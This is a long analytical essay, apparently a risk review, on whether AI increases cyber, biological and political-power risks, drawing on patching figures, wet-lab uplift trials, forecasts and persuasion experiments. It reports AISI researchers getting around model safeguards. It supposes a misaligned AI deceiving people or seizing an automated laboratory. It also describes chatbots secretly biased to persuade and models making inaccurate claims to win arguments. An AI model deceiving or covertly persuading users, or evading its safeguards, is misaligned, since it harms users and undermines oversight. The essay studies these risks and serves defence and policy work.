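Trail of Bits is right that 26% underestimates how often AI can fix an ordinary vulnerability, and 1Password is right that blocking a known exploit is a poor test of a patch. The best agents probably repair most ordinary flaws correctly and a minority of the most complex ones. They are improving, but they still write too many bad patches for anyone to skip review. Better instructions also help. In the Northwestern study, telling the agent how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

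There aren't enough people to review the vulnerabilities that AI finds. By 2 November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings in open-source software and reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had published fixes for 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, but KIberblick explains that this omits fixes Anthropic had found but not marked in its public list. Either figure is less than 2% of the findings. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

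Checking AI findings before reporting them reduces the burden on maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Patching is also easier for companies that repair their own code. Anthropic says its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

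VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, argues that the danger has been exaggerated. It found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This is somewhat reassuring about the published flaws, many of which had patches. But it is little evidence about the thousands that are still unpublished and unfixed, some of which attackers with a similar model could find themselves.

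### Installing fixes

A patch protects only the computers it is installed on. A recent example is PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in the programming language PHP that could, under certain conditions, let a stranger run code on the server. PHP runs about 70% of websites whose server language is known, according to OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026).

*PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security company Calif began studying PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July 2026. The researcher guided the search with expert knowledge of old PHP bugs, and Calif reported a method of attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Another security company, Wiz, made its own discovery on 19 August, according to a timeline on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Follow-up work on a 2024 audit had already turned up early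 signs of one flaw, but repairs stalled. Since three groups of defenders found related flaws within three weeks, capable attackers could probably have found them too.

The PHP project released patches on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. OpenAI thinks frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell*). That may be true, but only narrowly, since Amazon's decoy servers recorded an apparent exploit attempt on 17 October, four days before the patches. Nobody knows how that attacker learned of the flaw, but even a rumour can now be enough for AI agents to find an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents did so for another flaw when the developer knew only roughly what it was about.

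*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the next day. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attempts, and the vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the flaws were harder to exploit than expected.

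SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one researcher later recorded 35 break-ins on decoy servers that he had deliberately made easy to attack. By 26 October there was still no publicly known victim. The head of Trail of Bits said the company had built an exploit that worked on ordinary servers, but had not released it. Attackers may therefore have had a usable flaw but no reliable exploit for it, and an exploit that often fails is much less useful for attacking millions of different servers at once.

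In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been an overreaction. The absence of known victims doesn't prove that it was, because many owners responded by patching or disconnecting their servers. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) adds that breaches are often discovered weeks or months later. It cites a count of more than five million internet addresses running PHP, many of them on old versions that may never get a patch. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that outdated versions were common from the start.

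Whether AI vulnerability discovery favours attackers or defenders depends on who controls the software. It should help defenders most where one organisation can find a flaw, fix it and update its users' computers automatically, as browser makers can. It helps attackers more where volunteers maintain the code, or where a hospital or small business has to install each update itself. Many hospitals and small businesses can't update easily, because other software they need works only with the old version.

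AISI found that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Seventy-one days of work on PHP fits within a four-month lead, but some people will keep running old versions for years. The long-run advantage that Barak expects for defenders will therefore probably reach old and neglected systems last.

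### Attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not new kinds of attack. The agency said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

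Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the October rate was about eight times as high. PHP2Shell can't explain the increase, because it was disclosed five days after the period ended. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but it is impossible to tell how many from the number of reports, and some organisations may simply have become quicker to notice or report a breach.

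The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). A lasting loss of critical infrastructure such as power or water would be a catastrophe, but targeting these services is much easier than disabling them.

Together these reports are fairly strong evidence that AI has made ordinary attacks more common, and they suggest that its unreliability has offered little protection. Someone who sends out thousands of low-effort attempts can ignore the failures, and blocking one address has little effect when the attacker can use another. The British finding that basic precautions still work is encouraging for organisations that take them, but neglected systems tend to lack them.

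### What would turn attacks into a catastrophe

More attacks would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. In 2017, the Russian military released NotPetya, malware that spread by itself and wiped computers. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild much of its computer network, but was operating again within weeks. NotPetya spread globally without modern AI, yet it fell well short of causing mass death or the lasting loss of vital services.

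A catastrophic attack would have to disable essential services in many places and keep them from recovering. One flaw in very widely used software, or a weakness in the cryptography that protects most communications, could let an attacker reach that many places. Lasting damage is harder to cause because power and water systems differ from place to place, many have manual controls, and operators can often restore computers from backups. An attacker can test an exploit on a copy of a web server, but rarely has a copy of a whole power grid. The easy testing that makes AI so good at finding flaws is therefore mostly unavailable for the stage of an attack that would cause a catastrophe.

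Attackers' motives also limit the danger. Criminals usually want their victims to survive and pay. The states most capable of attacking infrastructure may save that ability for a war, because using it earlier would invite retaliation and reveal their methods. A wartime attack by a state is therefore the most plausible way for AI-assisted hacking to cause a catastrophe directly. The state would have skilled people to check and correct the agents' work, so unreliability would slow the attack but not stop it.

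Many smaller attacks could also overwhelm the people who repair the damage. Suppose criminals disable two hospitals a day across a continent, and each takes 20 days to recover. About 40 hospitals would then be out of action at any time. If successful attacks rose fivefold, the number would reach 200, and if overstretched repair teams then took twice as long to restore each hospital, it would reach 400. This could happen without any attacker planning it or any agent completing more than one attack. The total depends as much on how fast hospitals recover as on how often attackers get in. Kasirzadeh describes this kind of accumulation.

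No public case has caused anything close to catastrophic harm. PHP2Shell came closest in reach, since the flaws were in software that much of the internet depends on, and attackers began trying to exploit them before there was a patch. But the main known harm was disruption because owners chose to switch off their services, and even a successful mass attack on websites would not by itself have cut off power or water for long. The unpublished weaknesses in current cryptography could have greater reach, but outsiders can't yet judge how serious they are.

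## Whether AI removes the main obstacles to biological attack

An attacker can test a software exploit in seconds on a private copy of a program, but in biology someone has to work by hand with living material, often for days, before learning whether a step succeeded. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) makes the same point about ordinary research. Checking an AI system's suggestions takes almost no time or money in mathematics and some kinds of programming, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

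AI might help an attacker in two ways. General chatbots give advice, such as explaining a method or suggesting why an experiment failed. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, propose new proteins, genes or genomes. Advice could help people with little training the most, while design tools are mainly useful to people with extensive training.

### Exam questions and written plans

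Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with AI than with the tools they already had, usually the internet. Models' knowledge is the easiest thing to measure. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about experiments that have gone wrong. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the test, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialties.

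Scores like that no longer reveal much about new models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that many biology benchmark tasks had stopped being informative. Recent gains were concentrated in the hardest tasks, which researchers also consider the most relevant to real risks.

Models can also help people write plans. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, people without expertise wrote laboratory plans for a virology task. Those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those using only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. For example, if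 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight benchmarks that need only a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with a scientific background and programming experience did longer tasks, typically one each. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. They beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but they did worse than the models alone, so they evidently didn't get all the help the models could provide, even without laboratory work.

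### The laboratory trial

Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial by the nonprofit Active Site. Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological answers.

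Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic code. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and could try each one as often as they liked. Staff judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

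| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Forecasters' median prediction for all three core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily have been due to chance. The difference on the cell-growing task narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

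The forecasts in the table come from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. They surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 40% for the AI group and 30% for the internet group. This may be because experts forget how difficult their work is for a beginner.

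### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

Reviewers can judge a plan feasible even if its author could never carry it out. Laboratory work requires completing a series of steps, and the hardest step matters most. AI made people about 25% more likely to grow cells successfully. If it had helped with nothing else, the share who completed all three core tasks would also have risen by about 25%, from 6.6% to roughly 8%, which is too small a difference for any realistic trial to detect.

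Novices also have trouble using the advice. A novice may follow bad advice for a week, where an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The models often gave participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but did worse at the DNA task, where they often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

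Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph to a model. Between the second and eighth weeks, that group lost some confidence in AI, while people without access became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The UK AI Security Institute is more positive about AI's help with hands-on laboratory work. It says novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, however, heavier users did no better at growing cells. The trial is better evidence for now, because the Institute has not yet published its detailed results and people who consult a model often may be more determined.

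### What a null result on older models can show

The trial is fairly good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not transform what a novice could do in eight weeks, but it is poor evidence that they made no difference, because so few people completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time.

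The other measures suggest a small benefit. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this combined estimate after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

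Conditions in the trial also differed from those of a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which made success easier. But they could work for only four hours a day, could not ask another person for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. A determined group could spend longer and include someone with training. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

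The trial ended in August 2025, and the models available at the end of 2026 are far more capable. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined what went wrong with the older models by comparing participants' AI conversations with their laboratory notebooks. The researchers work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and did the analysis with RAND.

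Sixty people in the AI group got far enough in the DNA task to request materials. In their final attempts, 31 of them used the wrong materials or the wrong method. Of the 29 who made the right choices, 12 (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, which suggested that most had failed for lack of manual skill, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

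This changes the explanation for many of the failures. A computer can choose materials and a method, and 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people. They also give better answers to badly worded questions. If all 60 people had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. It still suggests that better advice could have roughly doubled success at this task.

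### The dispute over hands-on skill

People who think novices pose little danger often argue that novices lack tacit knowledge, skill gained through experience that is hard to put into words. If this is the main obstacle, better chatbots will make little difference. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term combines skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that basic hands-on techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes can take years.

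Jia and colleagues, who are also at SecureBio, argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills that many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students, including some in high school, compete each year to engineer biological systems. Training material is widely available, and many procedures tolerate some error.

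The trial supports part of this argument. Growing cells was thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half the people with only the internet taught themselves to do it. The evidence is weaker for the complete set of core tasks, which about 94% of participants failed to finish even with a laboratory provided. Manual skill also remained an obstacle in the DNA task, where 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed.

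Both sides are therefore partly right. Wrong advice and lack of skill each stopped many people. Only wrong advice is sure to become less of an obstacle as models improve, but people can also overcome much of their lack of skill by practising for longer. Inexperience delays would-be attackers and reduces the number who could succeed, but governments shouldn't rely on it alone.

AI systems still lack some of the judgement that takes biologists years to acquire. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria came from what the laboratory decided, so the test may have marked down some reasonable alternatives.

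The agents often showed that they had the relevant knowledge once they were given a one-sentence hint. This suggests that an expert who knows which hint to give could benefit more than a novice, who would not recognise that the agent needed one. In the near term, agents may therefore most help people who already have some training. There are far fewer of them than novices, and Amodei suspects that people with the skill to cause mass death seldom want to.

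Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. The cases do not prove that anyone intended harm, because much legitimate research could also support weapons development. But since they involved trained people, they are a reason not to judge the danger only by trials on beginners.

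### Biological design tools

Design tools can be wrong most of the time and still be useful if a laboratory can test their suggestions. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

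That is a hit rate of about 5%, which was enough because the researchers had a good test. A working bacteriophage kills bacteria in a dish, so failures were easy to recognise and harmed nobody. The experiment also depended on skilled people to choose the starting point, filter the designs and do the laboratory work.

A weapon designer would not have such a good test, because no experiment in a dish can reliably predict how a new disease would spread through a population. The bacteriophage result is a real advance in that AI designed a simple, functioning virus, but it doesn't show that AI can design one more dangerous to people than existing viruses.

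Current tools also do badly beyond familiar examples. Experts described recent progress as refinement rather than a fundamental shift, according to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. Large biological models still struggled to predict the effects of mutations in viruses, and specialised tools outperformed them on specific tasks.

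A chatbot agent could let people use design tools they don't understand. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes tests in which agents could operate AI tools for protein design but were inconsistent at applying them. A specialist would often notice when an agent had used a tool badly, but a novice might not find out until the laboratory work failed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, warns that most biological AI tools are open-weight. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards, according to a summary of the same name by BISI, a British think tank. In the same summary, 23% of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse and 61.5% of those are fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools is both.

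These figures measure the potential for misuse, but many of the same abilities are useful in medicine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of a system that identifies a harmful biological mechanism and could also identify a treatment. Restricting every such tool would slow the development of vaccines and drugs. For now, the lack of safeguards mainly benefits well-equipped experts, including those working for states, because they can test many designs and recognise the few that work.

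### How slow checks limit an attacker

The answers to most of the five questions about unreliable agents indicate that unreliability protects well against biological attack. The work involves a long series of dependent steps, results are slow to check, failures cause serious setbacks, and people have to do the physical work. How much protection this gives depends on how often each attempt succeeds.

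Suppose one stage of a project takes two weeks to attempt and succeeds 5% of the time. A group making one attempt at a time needs 14 attempts, or 28 weeks, for a slightly better than even chance of success. A software tester could make 14 attempts in minutes. Suppose also that each failure has a 5% chance of leading to the group's discovery, perhaps through a suspicious purchase or an accident. The group's chance of succeeding before anyone stops it is then about 51%, however long it is willing to continue.

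Slowness and detection both depend on attackers failing often, so better advice from AI would weaken both defences at once. As a hypothetical example, if AI raised the group's success rate per attempt from 5% to 20%, the group would need only four attempts for a better than even chance of success, and its chance of succeeding before discovery would rise to about 83%.

AI could also reduce the need for people to do laboratory work by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that agents can now operate biological design tools and some laboratory equipment. Automated laboratories could let a computer run many experiments without a skilled technician. These laboratories could also help defenders if their operators check customers and monitor their orders.

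A misaligned AI system would face the same obstacles as a human attacker, and it also could not do physical laboratory work itself. It would have to recruit people, deceive them or gain control of an automated laboratory, and persist through many failures. As long as agents are unreliable and most laboratories need people, human misuse of AI is therefore a more plausible route to a biological catastrophe than a misaligned system acting on its own.

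### What forecasters think the risk is

There have been too few catastrophic biological attacks to measure the risk from past cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Parry and colleagues, at the same institute, later asked 77 forecasters a similar question about an outbreak that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their definition included accidental releases from laboratories.

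| Survey and scenario | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 2025 experts: baseline | 0.3% |
| 2025 experts: AI matches a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| 2025 experts: AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |
| Later survey: before the Active Site results | 0.3% |
| Later survey: after the Active Site results | 0.2% |
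| Later survey: a repeat trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

The 2025 figure of 1.5% is not a good estimate of the current risk, even though the institute and SecureBio had already found that o3 matched top virologists on the test, which most of the experts had not expected until after 2030. Forecasters in the later survey, who answered after AI had passed that mark, put the baseline risk at only 0.3%. The two surveys used different panels, so the comparison isn't clean, but the experts most likely overestimated how much practical ability a high test score implies.

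The trial changed opinions only a little. Of the 65 people who answered the follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. These predictions may prove too low. If better advice doubled the number of people who succeeded at the DNA task, and the extra people did as well on the other tasks as those who had succeeded without it, overall success would be about 10%.

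A yearly risk of 0.2% adds up to about 2% over a decade, and a yearly risk of 1.5% adds up to about 14%. The difference matters greatly for policy, but the available evidence is not enough to tell which is closer to the true risk. In the later survey's first round, the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Discussion and the trial results brought the forecasts closer together, but that doesn't show they became more accurate.

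*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reaches similar figures by a different method, combining historical cases with expert estimates to model attacks by one person. It assumes that AI makes an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates able to produce a fairly complex virus and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. At those figures, an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people, so most of the estimated harm comes from rare but extreme events.

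### Safeguards and the case for precaution

With strong safeguards, the 2025 experts' forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing almost nine tenths of the increase caused by AI. These safeguards included keeping the most capable models closed, making them resistant to jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its rules), and legally requiring companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. The lower forecast assumes that all the safeguards are in place, but not all of them are. For example, Gounder notes gaps in the screening of DNA orders.

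Leading AI companies added precautions before anyone had shown that their models could help a novice make a weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they did so because their tests could not rule it out. The reasoning is that waiting for proof would be dangerous, since the clearest proof might be an attack. Trials also take so long that the models have changed before the results appear. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025, but newer models were available by the time it published the results in February 2026.

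Wrongly removing safeguards could also do much more harm than wrongly keeping them. GovAI values the extra deaths in its scenario at about $100 billion a year. Even if there were only a one in ten chance that AI gave this much help, safeguards that removed half the added risk would be worth about $5 billion a year. Critics can reasonably reply that filters also block doctors and researchers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that too much secrecy can hinder preparation for epidemics and independent safety research. These are good reasons to give verified researchers broader access, but weak reasons to remove the filters from public chatbots.

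Existing safeguards are useful but far from complete. The UK AI Security Institute found ways around the protections of every system it tested. An expert needed about ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours to get them from another released six months later. A novice would probably need much longer. Open-weight models are much harder to protect.

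Like Barak, the Institute argues that safeguards on the best models can still give people time to build better defences. AI could help build some of those defences. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina says AI is already changing how people develop systems for tracking disease, in an article republished by Portside as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026).

The best defence also depends on who the attacker is. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that recommends nine layers of protection. Cutting off information and materials may stop someone working alone, but it mostly can't stop a state, which must be deterred instead. A state already has laboratories and trained staff who can check what an AI system suggests, so unreliable agents and filtered chatbots would hinder it least. Its main reasons for restraint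 are fear of retaliation and the danger that a disease would spread to its own people.

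## Whether persuasion and surveillance by AI could help people seize power

Fear of retaliation can deter a government from attacking another country, but not from using AI against its own citizens. A government that does the latter also has less need for reliable agents, because persuasion and surveillance consist of millions of small, independent tasks, and AI can do many of them badly without spoiling the rest.

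### Why persuasion tolerates errors

Suppose a chatbot talks to 1,000 voters and wins over 20. It has failed with the other 980, but the campaign has still gained 20 votes. A chatbot half as persuasive would win over 10, and the campaign could get the same 20 by having it talk to twice as many people. Each failed conversation uses only a little computing time. The chatbot also doesn't need a long-term plan, because the people running the campaign choose the goal, the audience and the message.

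Persuading one more voter almost never changes who governs, so persuasion helps someone seize power only if it reaches a very large number of people or the few whose cooperation matters most, such as army officers. In one way this makes persuasion harder than hacking, where a single working exploit may be enough.

Voters who regret a choice can also usually reverse it at the next election, so changing their minds is not in itself a catastrophe. A lasting loss of self-government requires someone to gain power and then stop others from taking it back, for example by controlling the courts or jailing rivals. AI persuasion could help such a person win office, or later convince soldiers and officials that illegal orders are legitimate.

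### How persuasive AI is in experiments

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants rate their agreement with a political statement, chat with an AI model instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. Researchers then compare them with a control group that had no persuasive chat.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected about 77,000 responses from adults in the UK. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average chat lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

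In the same month, *Nature* published a study by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The researchers ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

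Two larger questions remained: whether AI could persuade better than skilled people, and whether it could get people to act. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people would sign a real petition with their name and email address.

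| What the AI argued about | Immediate effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| Policy issues (*Science*, 2025) | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, on average | 36–42% of one model's effect after a month |
| The candidate a US voter opposed (*Nature*, 2025) | Between 1.5 and 4 points | About a third after a month |
| The candidate a Canadian or Polish voter opposed (*Nature*, 2025) | About 10 points | |
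| Policy issues, against human persuaders (2026) | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for people | 1.9 points for AI after 5 to 10 months, and no detectable effect for people |
| Signing a petition (2026) | 19.7 percentage points more people signed | |

The American result is given as a range because accounts of it differ. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports a shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters and 1.5 among likely Harris voters. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives about 2.3 and almost 4. Waldron puts the larger shift at about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier campaigns. But Science News notes that the chatbots seldom changed how Americans planned to vote. Making people feel warmer toward a candidate they oppose may have little effect on an election in which nearly everyone has already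 decided.

AI models were more persuasive than the experts, beating the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. None of the human persuaders did better than the AI average. In a further test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, AI raised the average donation per person by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence. AI's advantage was gone when the researchers offered participants another bonus about four and a half months later.

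In the petition study, the conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting action from changes of opinion. Opinions moved mainly among people who had disagreed, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. AI may therefore be at least as useful for getting supporters to act as for changing opponents' minds. But signing a petition takes little effort and carries little risk, so the result is weak evidence about whether a chatbot could get a soldier to fire on a crowd.

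### Why false claims don't weaken the effect

In the *Science* study, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Differences in later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

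The factual claims seem to explain much of the effect. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with an effect about 0.3 points larger. This also helps explain how AI beat the debaters, apparently by saying more rather than by understanding people better. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word message, while the AI models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching.

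Making more claims made the models less accurate. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed. About 30% of the claims a model made using these methods would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. David Rand, who worked on both of the 2025 studies, suggests that a model eventually runs out of good facts and uses worse ones.

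The falsehoods look like a by-product rather than the reason for the success. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the later contest with debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with similar amounts of persuasion, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

An engineer would have to do a great deal of checking to use an agent that gets 30% of its facts wrong. A dishonest campaign can leave the errors in, because the harm falls on its audience. An honest campaign would have to check the claims or lose some of its advantage, so unreliability mildly favours dishonest campaigns here.

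Keeping the best models away from such people would not help much. In the *Science* study, a small open model that could run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o once a second model picked its best replies.

### The difficulty of reaching people

All these results depend on people having the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when nobody asks them to. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

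Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation of the kind usually used in experiments moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, support would have shifted by an estimated 1 percentage point in the first case and 21 in the second.

One reason was that the subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people with the altered chatbot never encountered it, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested questions to encourage economic topics. Another was that a passing remark in a chat about something else is much weaker than a conversation about the subject. Even among people who did receive the message, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

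People also rated the altered chatbot as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that biased its chatbot more strongly would be easier to catch. Velez and colleagues give the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, which quickly became national news.

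This is the best available evidence on what a company could achieve by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions. A company might achieve more, because the researchers deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and did not train it to persuade. On the other hand, they paid people to use it and picked a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so the effect on a presidential election might be even smaller.

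Small effects can matter when an election is close. If half of all voters used the same chatbot and it moved 1% of those users from the leading candidate to the runner-up, it would shift half a percentage point of the vote, enough to reverse a lead of just under one point. But the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to rely on, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

Campaigns can start political conversations with voters themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some reportedly use AI to answer the replies. But most people won't argue with a stranger for 14 minutes, the median chat length in the debater experiment, without being paid. If 2% of an electorate did, and their opinions moved by 10 points, the average across the electorate would move by 0.2 points. Most of that shift would fade within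 months, so the campaign would need to hold the chats in the final weeks for it to last until the vote.

### Influence operations and the swarm forecast

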